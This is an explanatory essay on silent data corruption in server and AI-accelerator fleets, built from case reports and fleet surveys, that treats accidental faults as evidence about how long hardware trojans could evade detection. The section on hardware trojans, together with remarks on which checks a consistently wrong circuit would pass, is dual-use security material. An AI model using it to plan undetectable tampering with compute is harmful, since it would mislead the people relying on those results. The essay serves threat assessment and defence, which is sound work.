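# Silent data corruption in large computing fleets as evidence about undetected arithmetic errors

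## What silent data corruption is and why it matters for tampered chips

Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong result that computer hardware produces without raising an error signal. The program keeps running, the system logs show no error, and later computations use the wrong result. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021), a paper about Facebook's servers, gives the example of a processor that multiplies 2 by 3 and returns 5.

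Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, using data from Google's machines, that about one chip in a thousand causes SDC. The rate covers both ordinary processors and AI accelerators (the GPUs and similar chips that train and run large models). Meta gives roughly the same figure for its own hardware. The risk is small for someone with one laptop, but a company's fleet (all the machines it runs) may hold hundreds of thousands of chips. At that rate, a fleet of half a million chips would have about 500 bad ones in use.

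Operators study these chips because they lose data, money and engineers' time to them. The studies are also relevant to security, because someone with access to a chip's design or factory could deliberately alter its arithmetic circuits. The people running the software would then get wrong numbers without any alarm, much as they do with an accidental defect. Several large operators have published records of accidental defects, which may hint at how long a deliberate alteration would go undetected.

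### The assumption that chips fail visibly

Most software relies on a processor either computing correctly or failing obviously, by crashing or hanging. Engineers call this the fail-stop assumption. Programmers seldom state it in their code, but they leave out checks that would be needed without it. For example, a storage system may keep three copies of a file in case a disk fails, yet compute the file's contents only once, on one processor, so an undetected error in that computation would end up in all three copies.

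For decades the assumption caused few problems. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Google, attributes this to chips that passed their factory tests and ran within their specifications. It links more recent errors to smaller circuit features and more elaborate, specialised designs. Google became aware of the problem in 2016 and 2017, and its engineers came to call a processor core that miscomputes in this way "mercurial". Facebook (now Meta) began investigating in 2018. Its first report describes a machine that was losing files while its health monitoring showed nothing wrong.

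### Why error-correcting memory does not catch a wrong product

Servers use error-correcting codes (ECC) to protect stored data from corruption. The hardware computes a few extra bits from each block of data before storing it, then checks that the data and extra bits still agree when it reads them back. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) explains that a common version repairs any single flipped bit in a block and detects any two.

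If the multiplier computes 2 × 3 = 5, the memory hardware works out the correct extra bits for 5 and stores both. Every later read confirms that the 5 is intact, because the extra bits were computed from the 5 without using the 2 or the 3.

Checking the multiplication itself requires a second calculation. Some arithmetic units have a simple one built in, such as a residue check, which compares remainders. For example, 3 leaves no remainder when divided by 3, so 2 × 3 must leave none either. A result of 5 leaves a remainder of 2, so the check flags an error. But Dixit and colleagues point out that many of a processor's data paths have no such protection. Full protection means building the circuit twice and comparing the outputs, which, according to Mitra and colleagues, adds more than 100 percent to the area and energy of the duplicated part. Few would accept that overhead in an ordinary server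 chip.

### Faults that last and errors that come and go

A transient fault is a one-off error on healthy hardware. A particle from a cosmic ray or the chip's packaging deposits charge in the silicon and flips a bit. Rerunning the calculation gives the right answer. A permanent fault is a physical flaw caused by manufacturing or wear.

The confusing part is that a permanent fault may produce errors only now and then. *Dependability in Embedded Systems* (2024), a survey, puts such intermittent faults in a class of their own, while Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, count them as permanent faults that show only under some operating conditions. Calling them permanent seems more useful for the fleet evidence, since the flaw stays in the chip even while the errors are away. (Meta muddies things a little by using "transient" for errors that depend on load or temperature.)

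Timing explains much of this behaviour. A circuit has to finish each operation before the next tick of the chip's clock. If a flaw makes one path slightly slow, the signal still arrives in time on most ticks, but it arrives late when the voltage sags or the clock runs faster, and the circuit captures a wrong value. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* that every fault they caught on ByteDance's GPUs was permanent, meaning that errors kept recurring on the same devices. Yet when they ran one small training program 50 times with identical settings on a GPU that had already produced such errors, only one run went wrong.

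Even a fault that has nothing to do with timing margins can behave like this. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *ITHICA* by fault injection, which means deliberately altering values in a simulation or a running program to imitate a hardware error. In a simulated processor, they permanently fixed at 1 the internal signal that marks an instruction's first input as ready. Then they ran two identical multiplications back to back. The first started before its input had arrived from memory and multiplied a leftover zero. The input had arrived by the time the second started, so its product was correct. They argue that faults of this kind are the most likely to escape factory testing, because a test has to create the right circumstances as well as use the right numbers.

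The flaws described so far affect single chips, whereas a design error affects most or all chips of the design. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, discovered that Intel's early Pentium processors returned slightly wrong quotients for certain pairs of numbers, because a lookup table in the division circuit had missing entries. Checking one chip of a design against another cannot detect a shared fault, which is an error that every chip of the design makes in the same way. Two of those Pentiums, for example, would have given the same wrong quotient.

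### How a faulty chip passes its factory tests

Manufacturers test every chip before shipping it. Mitra and colleagues describe scan tests, which push patterns of 1s and 0s through the logic and read the response, and system-level tests, which run real workloads. Defective chips that pass these tests are called test escapes.

Faulty chips get through partly because testing time is expensive. Manufacturers tend to consider more than several minutes per chip impractical, whereas the tests that data centres run to find bad chips can last hours. Even hours are not enough to test every case. A multiply-accumulate unit, for example, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum, which is the basic step of the matrix multiplication that AI models depend on. With two 16-bit inputs and a 32-bit sum, there are 2^64 possible combinations. Testing them all on one unit at a billion per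 second would take about 585 years, and would still miss any fault that appears only at a different voltage or temperature.

Engineers also generate the test patterns from simplified models of defects, such as a wire stuck at 0 or 1, but real defects often behave differently. Mitra and colleagues cite an estimate that, for one class of defects, more than 90 percent of the chips the tests catch behave in ways these models cannot account for, so the tests catch those chips largely by luck.

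Some faulty chips worked well enough when they left the factory. A weak structure can hold up through testing and then give way after weeks or months of work, which engineers call an early-life failure. Of the defective chips that Google sent back to vendors for analysis, 29 percent failed tests they had once passed, though Google chose those chips because they looked interesting, so the share may be different for faulty chips in general. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* that some machines a cloud provider had pulled from service had also passed their initial checks and begun failing only after use in training.

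### What one wrong bit does

The harm from a wrong result depends heavily on which bits are wrong. Large language models mostly train in a 16-bit number format, bfloat16, according to *ZipCCL* (2026). It works like scientific notation in base two, with 1 bit for the sign (s), 8 for the exponent (e) and 7 for the fraction (m, read as a whole number from 0 to 127):

x = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m/128)

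The number 0.5 has s = 0, e = 126 and m = 0. Here is what a single flipped bit does to it:

| Bit flipped | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50390625 (about 0.8 percent more) |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |

The highest exponent bit represents 128, so flipping it raises the stored exponent e from 126 to 254 and the value to 2^127. Ko and colleagues show that flipping one fraction bit changes an ordinary number by at most half its size.

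The effect of a flip also depends on the starting value. The highest exponent bit of 4.0 is 1, so flipping it shrinks the number to about 1.2 × 10^−38, which is zero for most purposes. The same flip turns 1.0 into infinity and 1.5 into NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for undefined results such as zero divided by zero.

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU at the level of individual logic gates and found that most bit-flip errors changed more than one bit. The table gives a rough sense of the range of possible damage, but it represents the typical real error poorly.

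### From one chip to a whole training run

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it does, in many repeated steps. In each step, the model makes predictions on a batch of examples, and the program computes the loss, which measures how wrong those predictions were. It then computes the gradient, which gives for each weight how the loss would change if that weight moved a little, and uses it to adjust the weights. The program periodically saves the state of the run as a checkpoint, so that training can restart from there after a failure.

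Large training runs spread the work over thousands of chips, often by keeping many copies of the model. Each copy, called a data-parallel replica, runs on its own group of chips and processes different examples. The replicas average their gradients before each weight update, so they all make the same adjustment.

That averaging also spreads one bad chip's error to all the others. If 1,000 replicas have roughly equal values for a gradient entry and one value is 0.8 percent too high, the average rises by about 8 parts in a million. If the bad value is instead 1.7 × 10^38, the average is about 1.7 × 10^35, and every replica receives it. A NaN is worse, because adding anything to NaN gives NaN.

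Meta describes NaNs spreading until the whole cluster halts, which prompts engineers to look for the source. But a wrong gradient within the normal range triggers no alarm. Training seems to progress, and the effects can take weeks or months to show, by which time restarting from a checkpoint may no longer help. The size of an error is also not a reliable guide to its harm. *TrainSDC* (2026) notes that some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and leave lasting damage.

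### Hardware trojans and the inference from accidents

A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture. It typically has a trigger circuit that waits for some condition and a payload that does the harm when the condition occurs. If the trojan is in the arithmetic datapath (the circuits that add, multiply and otherwise transform numbers), the payload produces a wrong result.

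Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, pointed out that many chip companies own no factory, so other firms handle their designs and could tamper with them. In their experiments on small image classifiers, trojans in an average of 0.03 percent of one layer's neurons were enough to force a chosen input into a chosen class, and the test data did not reveal the change. *FINN-Tro* (2026) demonstrated a trojan on a working board. FINN is a tool that converts a neural network into a circuit for a programmable chip, and the attack inserts the trojan while the tool generates code for the network's last matrix-arithmetic unit. A counter triggers the trojan, which then shifts or swaps the network's output scores. No check in the design process caught it. On the board, accuracy fell as intended while speed stayed close to normal.

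Accidental faults sometimes corrupt results for months before anyone finds the chip, even though nobody designed them to hide. An attacker could choose errors that are harder to notice, which suggests that a trojan in the arithmetic could last as long or longer. This inference needs testing because a trojan may differ from an accidental fault, which usually affects one chip among many good ones and serves no purpose.

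To see how far the argument holds, one has to ask the same things of every study. One is the detection delay, the time between a chip's first wrong result and the moment someone identifies the chip as faulty. Often nobody can say when the first wrong result happened, and the best available figure is the time since the chip last passed a test. There is also a bias that no study can fully remove, which is that a chip enters the record only after somebody has caught it. (Detection delay is different from the time a single error takes to surface, which Mitra and colleagues put at up to billions of clock cycles. On a modern processor that is a matter of seconds.)

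Another is whether the wrong results stayed inside one program or spread to stored data, other machines or every replica of a model.

The last is what exposed the fault. Sometimes it was a crash, or a user who noticed missing data. Sometimes it was a stress test, a fixed set of demanding computations run to find defective chips. Operators also use replay, which repeats a computation on the same inputs and checks that the results match bit for bit, and they compare a suspect chip's results against a healthy reference, a result they trust to be correct. A checksum test adds a second calculation that takes little compute and whose answer has to agree with the main one. Which method exposed the fault matters a lot for trojans. Replay on the same chip, for instance, can catch an intermittent fault but would miss a circuit that gives the same wrong answer every time.

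## Case reports of single faulty chips

A few operators have described single faulty chips in enough detail to trace an error from its first visible effect to the part that caused it. The earliest accounts concern ordinary server processors at Facebook and Google. Later ones, from the AI startup Adept and ByteDance, concern accelerators that went wrong while training large models.

### Facebook's missing files

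Facebook stored files compressed when they were not being read and decompressed them on request. The work ran on Spark, which splits a large job among many machines. Before decompressing a file, the software computed its size and proceeded only if the size was greater than zero, as it should be for any valid file with contents.

The first symptom was missing files in the database of decompressed output. An application with its own list of the compressed files could not recover the missing files, so it failed, and eventually the query system reported critical data loss. When a user reran the same job on a cluster, the problem appeared only some of the time.

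Dixit and colleagues do not say what was suspected first, but little in the evidence pointed to a processor. The faulty machine's event and kernel logs were clean, so anyone looking for broken hardware would have had no reason to pick it out.

Several engineering teams traced the problem to a single host by logging every step on every worker machine. They then reduced the job until they could reproduce the failure on that host alone, but it still failed only some of the time. The job ran as many parallel threads. When the engineers limited it to one, the randomness disappeared, and core 59 gave wrong answers for certain numbers every time.

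The size calculation used a power function. On core 59, the whole-number part of 1.1^53 always came out as 0, when the right answer is 156. Other results from the same processor had little in common:

| Calculation (whole-number part) | Faulty processor | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1^−3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1^3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.1^52 | 142 | 142 |
| 1.1^53 | 0 | 156 |
| 1.1^68 | 0 | 652 |
| 1.1^78 | 1,692 | 1,692 |
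| 1.1^107 | 32,809 | 26,854 |

Some wrong answers were zero, and one was about 22 percent too high. This core would have passed a test that used only the powers 52 and 78.

The engineers still had to find out which operation inside the power function was failing. The function rewrites a power in base two:

x^y = 2^(y × log₂ x)

The calculation of 1.1^53 takes the base-two logarithm of 1.1 (about 0.1375), multiplies that by 53 to get about 7.29, and raises 2 to that power. An error in any of these steps could make the answer wrong.

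The usual way to find the faulty step is to run the program one instruction at a time in a debugger and compare each result with a reference. Facebook's engineers could not do this directly because their program was in Scala, which the computer translates into machine instructions only while the program runs. They had no finished list of instructions to step through, so they used a profiling tool to print the instructions as the computer generated them. The first printout had 430,000 lines and did not show the order in which the processor had executed the instructions.

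They then cut the code down by hand, removing jumps to fixed memory addresses, calls to outside libraries and Scala's internal bookkeeping, and added code to feed in numbers and read out results. The resulting 60 lines still produced the error. They found the faulty instruction by stepping through those lines and checking each instruction's inputs, stored values and output.

Neither the paper nor Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021), a short summary of the same work, gives dates for the steps in this case. According to the summary, corruption of this kind can take months to debug and resolve. It is unknown when core 59 first went wrong or how many files were lost as a result.

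The processor computed a power incorrectly as 0, which gave the program a file size of 0. The program therefore skipped the file, leaving a gap in a database that other software relied on. It used the 0 once and discarded it, so the wrong number was gone by the time anyone noticed the problem. When the result was wrong but not zero, the program could write a truncated file with no end marker.

Facebook later ran the cut-down test on other servers and found more machines that failed it. This could mean that the processor design has a weakness that becomes a fault on some chips, or that different defects happen to cause errors in the same calculation. The two accounts don't include enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

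### The library change at Google

In Google's best-documented case, a large data-analysis pipeline began to give wrong answers. The investigation led to a recent change in a low-level library (shared code that many other programs call). The errors had started with that change, so engineers had good reason to blame software.

But the change was correct. It made servers rely more on certain instructions that programs had rarely used before, and on a small subset of machines, manufacturing defects made those instructions give wrong results. Google's engineers could establish this only by comparing the results with the expected ones. *Cores that don't count* concludes that small changes in code can cause large shifts in reliability.

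Google gives no dates for the case. The machines may have had the defects for a long time while hardly any program used the affected instructions. Because detection delay starts at the first wrong result, a chip could be defective for years before then and still have a short detection delay.

The paper then lists other faults, and David Rosenthal's commentary *Unreliability At Scale* (2021) reprints the full list. The entries are brief and omit who suspected what and how long each search took, but they indicate how far the errors reached.

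Some faults destroyed or damaged stored data. In one storage system, corruption affected garbage collection, which clears away data no longer in use, and the system lost data that was still in use. Other faults broke locks, which are supposed to stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once, and this corrupted application data and caused crashes. Errors in the kernel, the core of the operating system, crashed whole machines as well as individual programs.

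A corrupted database index made some queries return wrong results, depending on which copy of the database answered them. Each copy was served by a different core. A user who repeated such a query could get a correct answer the second time, which would make the first error look like a passing glitch.

At least one fault repeatedly flipped bits in pieces of text, always at the same position. Google's engineers thought a coding mistake was unlikely to cause this. Such regularity helps engineers recognise a faulty chip, but core 59 showed no similar pattern.

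### The encryption fault that cancelled itself

One case on Google's list involves AES, a widely used encryption standard. A faulty core encrypted data incorrectly, in the same way every time. Decrypting the data on that core recovered the original, but decrypting it on any other core produced gibberish.

A toy cipher shows how this can happen. Suppose the rule is to move each letter three places forward in the alphabet, so that A becomes D. A faulty core moves it four places instead and produces E. To decrypt, the core moves the letter back by four and recovers A. A healthy core moves E back by three and gets B. AES is far more complicated, but it also derives a series of working keys from the secret key, and a fault that always spoiled those working keys in the same way would cancel out like this. (Google does not explain the actual mechanism.)

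A natural test of encryption software is to encrypt something, decrypt it and check that the result matches the original. This core would pass that test every time. Replaying the computation on the same core would not reveal the fault either, so finding it requires a second core or a known correct answer.

In such a case, every file looks fine as long as the faulty core both encrypts and decrypts the data, and the amount of wrongly encrypted data keeps growing. The problem appears when another core tries to read some of it. Taking the faulty core out of service, the obvious remedy, could then leave the data unreadable, because that core may be the only one that can decrypt it.

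### Adept's NaN

During a large training run at Adept, a NaN appeared without warning. *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware* (Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani, 2023) describes how Adept's engineers restarted from the last good checkpoint on the same machines. The training curve looked identical to the first run's, except that the NaN appeared at a different step.

They suspected hardware fairly early. In their experience, a well-configured transformer (the type of network behind large language models) almost never goes from normal values to NaN in a single step unless the hardware is faulty. They lacked proof, because two healthy training runs can also differ slightly.

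The differences come from rounding. In bfloat16, the next number after 256 is 258, so adding 1 to 256 and then adding another 1 still gives 256. But adding the two 1s together first gives 2, and adding that to 256 gives 258. Chips that add long lists of numbers in parallel may use a different order each time, so small differences between runs need not mean that anything is broken.

Adept's engineers removed this source of doubt by making training deterministic, so that healthy hardware had to produce exactly the same numbers on every run. The repeated runs matched until the first NaN, which again came at different steps. Then one run produced a slightly different loss from all the earlier runs, with no NaN. The ECC counters showed nothing unusual. Without the identical runs for comparison, nobody would have had reason to question that loss value.

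To find the faulty machine, Adept's engineers ran the same deterministic job separately on every machine and waited for one to produce a different result. One did within 1,000 seconds. They replaced it, and the restarted job ran for weeks without a NaN. The account omits how long the earlier investigation took. The engineers could not tell when the machine had started to fail, and they wondered whether it had affected earlier runs too.

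Elsen and colleagues add from later experience that an error usually appears within 1,000 seconds, rarely takes up to 10,000, and almost never takes longer. This rule of thumb is probably too optimistic in general, because Lei and colleagues report that the time between errors on ByteDance's faulty GPUs ranged from seconds to days. A machine that makes an error once a week would most likely pass a three-hour test, and Adept would record it as healthy.

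Adept also began comparing checksums of the machines' weights at intervals, to catch any machine that made a mistake while updating its weights. Such a machine ends up with different weights from the rest. The comparison can't detect a wrong gradient, because the machines share their gradients and all end up with the same wrong weights.

Sometimes one machine's checksum differed from all the others, as expected. Once, about a third of the machines shared one checksum and the rest shared another. That many machines could not have produced the same error independently.

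The way the machines exchange gradients explained this. They pass numbers around a ring in two stages. In the first, each machine adds its own values to a running sum and passes it on. In the second, the finished sums travel around the ring, and each machine copies what it receives and passes it on. If a value changes on its way between two machines during the second stage, every later machine copies the wrong value.

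Suppose, for example, that a finished sum starts at machine 1 in a ring of 12 machines and changes between machines 8 and 9. Machines 9 to 12 then share a wrong value. If the sum changes between machines 4 and 5 instead, eight of the twelve machines have the wrong value, and a majority vote would choose it. Adept could not tell from the checksums alone which group was right.

Errors from communication between chips may be uncommon. Lei and colleagues saw none in their deployment and suggest the reason is the several layers of error checking on those links.

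### Ten runs from one checkpoint

At ByteDance, the first sign of a faulty GPU was a sudden jump in the loss. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ten training runs that engineers started from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in run 1 and in a similar way in run 2, as one would expect from a software bug, since bugs tend to recur at the same point in the program.

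Runs 3 and 4 went smoothly, and the engineers began to suspect silent data corruption (SDC). Runs 5, 6, 8 and 9 spiked again, but at different steps than before, which made a bug seem unlikely. The gradients also contained very large values at random times, which suggested a fault in the circuits that handle fractional numbers. The engineers stopped training and took the affected machines offline to confirm that one of them had a defective GPU.

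The first two runs both spiked, which could easily have led to the wrong conclusion. The ten runs suggest that each run had roughly a 60 percent chance of spiking, so two spikes in a row would happen by luck about 36 percent of the time. A team that stopped after two runs would have had a failure that seemed reproducible, and would probably have gone looking for the bug.

Zheng and colleagues do not say how long this search took. They write that ByteDance's engineers generally blamed the training software or the model's numerical stability first. The engineers often spent days or weeks isolating parts of the system and trying to reproduce the error, and usually accepted a hardware fault only after ruling out everything else. This was reasonable, because software bugs are much more common than faulty chips.

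The fault could also have corrupted the saved checkpoints. Training continues when the loss goes wrong, so the system can save a corrupted model as a good one, and restarting from that checkpoint brings the corruption back. The less often a fault shows, the more checkpoints become suspect before anyone notices it. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a fault that visibly disturbs the loss at a rate of 0.01 percent would take about 10,000 steps to notice, and at least ten checkpoints would be suspect by then.

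### Crashes in correct code

Another ByteDance case began with a crash and an error message. The model was a mixture of experts, which contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of them. The software must count how many tokens each expert will receive, set aside the right amount of memory, and then sort the tokens into those spaces.

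A wrong result corrupted this bookkeeping, and the program stopped with a shape mismatch, an error that means two blocks of data have incompatible sizes. For example, if four tokens should go to two experts, two to each, but an error drops one token from the list, the next operation cannot divide the remaining three into two groups of two.

The line of code named in the error message was correct, although the engineers suspected it. An earlier operation had corrupted the data, and the program had moved on to other work before it crashed, so reading the code more carefully would not have helped.

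A second crash started with an even simpler calculation. The program used division with remainder to keep each token's identification number within the size of the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 50,000 entries, the remainder after dividing by 50,000 can never exceed 49,999. The faulty GPU returned a number outside the permitted range, and the program crashed later when it used that number to look up an entry past the end of a table. A check right after the division would have exposed the fault, because correct arithmetic could not have produced that number.

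Zheng and colleagues give no separate search times for the two crashes. The effects probably spread less far than those of the loss spikes, because the program stopped before it could train for long on the wrong data. An error in a count or an address often crashes the program, whereas an error of similar size in a gradient can look like ordinary training noise. The crashes stalled the job, left its GPUs idle, and led engineers to spend time on code that was not at fault.

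Conversely, a software bug can be mistaken for a faulty chip. Lei and colleagues report that ByteDance's online detector once flagged what looked like a faulty chip but was actually a bug in the training software. The software had read invalid input and then written data outside its proper place in memory, so two computations that should have matched did not.

### Execution unit 94

Most cases are traced only to a faulty GPU, but Lei and colleagues traced one fault to a small part of the chip. A detector that checks results during training first flagged the GPU during a matrix multiplication. The vendor's diagnostic tests did not catch the fault.

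The engineers reproduced the error and compared the GPU's output, a table of 768 by 2,048 numbers, with the correct result. The wrong numbers recurred at fixed intervals across and down the table, mostly in groups of four neighbouring entries.

The pattern suggested that the fault was in a single execution unit, one of the many blocks in a GPU that calculate in parallel. A GPU divides a large multiplication into small tiles and distributes them among these units, so a faulty unit causes errors only in its own tiles. To check, the engineers added an instruction that reported which unit had produced each wrong number, and it was unit 94 every time.

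Unit 94 contains matrix cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers in one operation, and vector cores, which do more general arithmetic. With the same inputs, the vector cores gave correct results. The errors appeared only when the matrix cores ran a multiply-accumulate instruction that multiplied 16-by-16 blocks of bfloat16 numbers and added up the products in 32-bit precision.

This is the clearest case of a fault in an accelerator's arithmetic datapath, and the faulty circuit is the closest match to the kind a trojan might alter. But Lei and colleagues do not say how long the unit had been producing wrong results before the detector caught one, or how those results had affected the model.

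The vector cores in the same unit proved useful as a reference because they used different circuits for the same sum.

### A bit flip that ECC missed

Another GPU in Lei and colleagues' records had a memory fault. The training software saved a 32-bit number during the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions, and read it back during the backward pass, which computes the gradients. In between, one bit had changed from 0 to 1.

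The detector compared a result from the forward pass with a recomputed version from the backward pass and found a mismatch, although nothing had crashed. Lei and colleagues traced the mismatch to the GPU's high-bandwidth memory. They do not say how long the memory had been faulty, but the comparison caught this error within one training step, between saving a number and reusing it.

Ordinary ECC should repair a single flipped bit, but it did not respond here. Lei and colleagues suspect that the ECC had failed. It would also miss a bit that flipped before the hardware computed the extra bits used to detect errors. Either way, an ECC record with no errors is weak evidence that the data is sound, even for the memory errors that ECC is designed to catch.

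### The GPU that passed after a reboot

A GPU with a known fault can still pass offline tests. A diagnostic tool had already reported another memory fault in one of ByteDance's GPUs. As an experiment, engineers rebooted the machine and tested the GPU again, and it passed every offline test.

The corruption came back one month later. The online detector caught it, and the diagnostic tool reported the same fault as before. The reboot had temporarily hidden the symptoms but had not fixed the defect. Lei and colleagues do not report how the corruption affected the training job.

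For this GPU, the time since the last passed test would have been a misleading estimate of the detection delay. The chip was already faulty when it passed the test a month earlier, but someone who knew only the test result would conclude that it had broken since. The same could be true of any chip that has passed a test, so delays calculated this way may be too short.

### Cases that stay open

Case reports are most useful for showing how a fault causes errors and how those errors spread, which a count of faulty chips cannot show. The Facebook investigation traced missing files in a database to one faulty instruction, and Adept's showed how a single bad transfer can give a third of a cluster the same wrong numbers.

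The cases provide almost no evidence of how often such faults occur, because the operators chose which ones to describe. Core 59 belonged to one of hundreds of faulty processors that Facebook had identified by 2021. Facebook probably chose it as the published example partly because missing files and a neat wrong answer are easier to explain than slightly inaccurate numbers with no clear damage.

Published cases also tend to be ones in which engineers found the fault, which makes the problem look more solvable than it may be. ByteDance's detector raised six warnings about one GPU in a month. Lei and colleagues call the GPU highly suspicious, but offline diagnostic tools could not reproduce the problem, so there was no confirmed fault to trace to a circuit. The detector missed another faulty GPU because its errors occurred in a part of the computation that the detector did not cover. Engineers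 found that GPU only when they reviewed unexplained training failures. If it had produced slightly wrong numbers instead of causing a failure, they would have had no failure to investigate.

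## Surveys of processors in server fleets

Operators estimate how common faulty processors are by running test programs across whole fleets and counting the chips that return wrong answers. Google, Meta and Alibaba have published counts for their server processors (CPUs). The figures range from a few hundred to about a thousand faulty chips per million, but the companies used different tests and did not all count the same thing.

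### Google's counts

A server processor contains many cores, each of which runs its own instructions. In *Cores that don't count*, Google's engineers gave the company's first public figure, a few faulty cores per several thousand machines, but withheld the exact rate. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of Alibaba's fleet, suggests that Google may have withheld it for business reasons.

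Mitra and colleagues gave much more detail four years later. They report that Google replaces about 5,000 chips per million over their lifetime because of manufacturing defects, whereas the industry expects 100 to 500. Many of these chips fail visibly, by crashing or setting off a hardware alarm. Google's engineers run long tests on some of the replaced chips to see which ones also corrupt data silently. They count a chip as a cause of SDC if they find a bug-free program that runs incorrectly on it without any error signal.

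By this definition, an estimated one chip in a thousand is faulty overall, but the rate varied from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 server platforms from four generations. Manufacturers test recent chips more than older ones, but Mitra and colleagues see no real improvement. They warn against reading too much into the differences, since there has been more time for faults to appear in older platforms. They also treat these rates as minimums, because the tests miss some faulty chips.

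### Meta's Fleetscanner and Ripple

Meta reported in 2021 that it had found hundreds of faulty CPUs in hundreds of thousands of machines, and has since reported a rate of about one device in a thousand. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) describes the two testing systems Meta used to look for such chips.

Fleetscanner tests machines during maintenance. Before a machine gets new firmware, a new operating system or a repair, Meta moves the machine's live work to other machines. Fleetscanner then runs test calculations on the idle machine and compares the results with known correct answers. A machine that fails goes into quarantine for further study.

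Ripple runs very short tests on machines alongside their live programs. Meta's engineers adjust the amount of testing for each kind of workload so that the programs do not slow down noticeably.

In about three years, Fleetscanner ran 68 million tests that took 4 billion seconds in total, or about a minute each. Ripple runs 2.5 billion tests a month in about 100 million seconds, or 0.04 seconds each.

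Fleetscanner and Ripple could both find 70 percent of the faults detected by either system. Fleetscanner alone found another 23 percent, and Ripple alone found the remaining 7 percent. Ripple needed about 15 days to find the shared 70 percent, while Fleetscanner needed about six months. Fleetscanner can run longer and more disruptive tests. Ripple can expose faults that appear only when a core switches rapidly between test instructions and ordinary work, which a long uninterrupted test does not reproduce.

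These percentages cover most of the defects in a single family of CPU faults, and Dixit and colleagues expect other families to divide differently. They also exclude any faults that Meta did not find. Meta's engineers adapted Ripple's tests from Fleetscanner's, so the two systems probably miss many of the same faults, and the large overlap in what they detect is weak evidence that few faults escape both.

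### Alibaba's million processors

Wang and colleagues surveyed more than a million processors in 28 data centres over 32 months. They used 633 test programs from the chip manufacturer, most of which test a single processor feature, such as fractional arithmetic or the links between cores. The manufacturer confirmed every processor they counted as faulty.

The survey found 361 faulty processors per million. Across the nine chip designs, the rate ranged from 8 to 929 per million.

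Alibaba tested processors at four stages. The tests found 78 faulty processors per million on delivery from the factory, 18 after delivery to the data centre, and 231 when engineers installed a new system before putting a machine into production. Regular tests during production found another 35. Tests before production therefore found about 90 percent of the faulty processors, at least according to Alibaba's labels.

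The third stage caught far more chips than the first two, although all the stages used the same programs, and Wang and colleagues do not explain why. Perhaps the survey included machines deployed from 2017 onwards, while the tests began only in 2021. Machines deployed before the tests began would have missed the delivery tests, and some may have been first tested when engineers reinstalled them for a new service. If so, part of the 90 percent had already been in use for years.

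#### Faults that appear only in the heat

Wang and colleagues studied 27 of the faulty processors in depth. In six of them, the error rate rose exponentially with temperature. One processor failed a particular test only above 59 °C, a normal working temperature but well above its idle temperature of about 45 °C. Several days of testing below 59 °C produced no errors.

Heat also led to some confusing results. One core made mistakes only when other cores were busy. Those cores did not share the faulty part, but they did share a cooling system, so the busy cores warmed the faulty one. Another processor failed a test only if a more demanding test had run first and left it hot. In a third case, errors became rarer after Alibaba updated the software that ran its tests. The tests had not changed, but the updated software was more efficient and heated the chip less.

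#### Which instructions go wrong

The faults affected five kinds of operation:

- integer arithmetic and logic
- vector operations, which apply one instruction to several numbers at once
- floating-point arithmetic, which handles fractional numbers
- cache coherence, which keeps different cores' copies of the same data in agreement
- transactional memory, which lets a program make several changes to memory as a single step

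Of the 27 processors, 19 had faults in the first three kinds, and the other 8 had faults in the last two. These parts of a chip may be especially fragile because they are complicated. But Wang and colleagues point out that faults elsewhere could be just as common and not count as silent because they crash the machine.

The wrong floating-point results were usually close to the right ones. For 64-bit floating-point numbers, 99.9 percent of the wrong results were off by less than 0.02 percent. Errors in 32-bit integers were often much larger, and about 40 percent of them were larger than the correct value.

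In two processors, every test program that used a certain arctangent instruction could produce errors, and all other programs passed. Most faults were harder to trace. On another processor, only two of the seven test programs that used a defective instruction failed. Those two used the instruction far more often than the others, so Wang and colleagues concluded that heavy use helps trigger errors. Errors also became more frequent when they raised the load on a faulty processor while holding its temperature almost steady.

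Vavelidou and colleagues dispute how much of this is explained by how often an instruction is used. They checked individual instructions inside long programs on Google's servers and found that frequent use was a poor predictor of errors. The sequence of instructions leading up to the faulty one mattered more. The two findings may be compatible, because an instruction that a program uses a million times has many more chances to follow a sequence that triggers an error.

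### Faulty chips and corrupted runs

If one chip in a thousand is faulty, that does not mean one program run in a thousand gives a wrong result. A chip with a bad multiplier does no harm while it runs a program that never multiplies. Even a wrong product may have no effect, for example if the program then multiplies it by zero. And if the wrong number is a memory address, the program will probably crash, so the error is no longer silent.

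Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues (2025), in *Veritas*, a joint study by the University of Athens and Meta, estimate the rate of corrupted runs. For one defective core, they calculate how many runs of a program *w* a fault in an arithmetic unit *u* will corrupt during a time *t*:

corrupted runs = (t / T_w) × P_SDC(u, w) × P_faulty(u)

T_w is the time one run takes, so the first term is the number of runs. P_SDC is the chance that a fault in the unit silently changes the program's output. P_faulty is the chance that a defective core's fault is in this unit. The fleet-wide total is the sum of the results for all units and programs, multiplied by the number of defective cores in the fleet.

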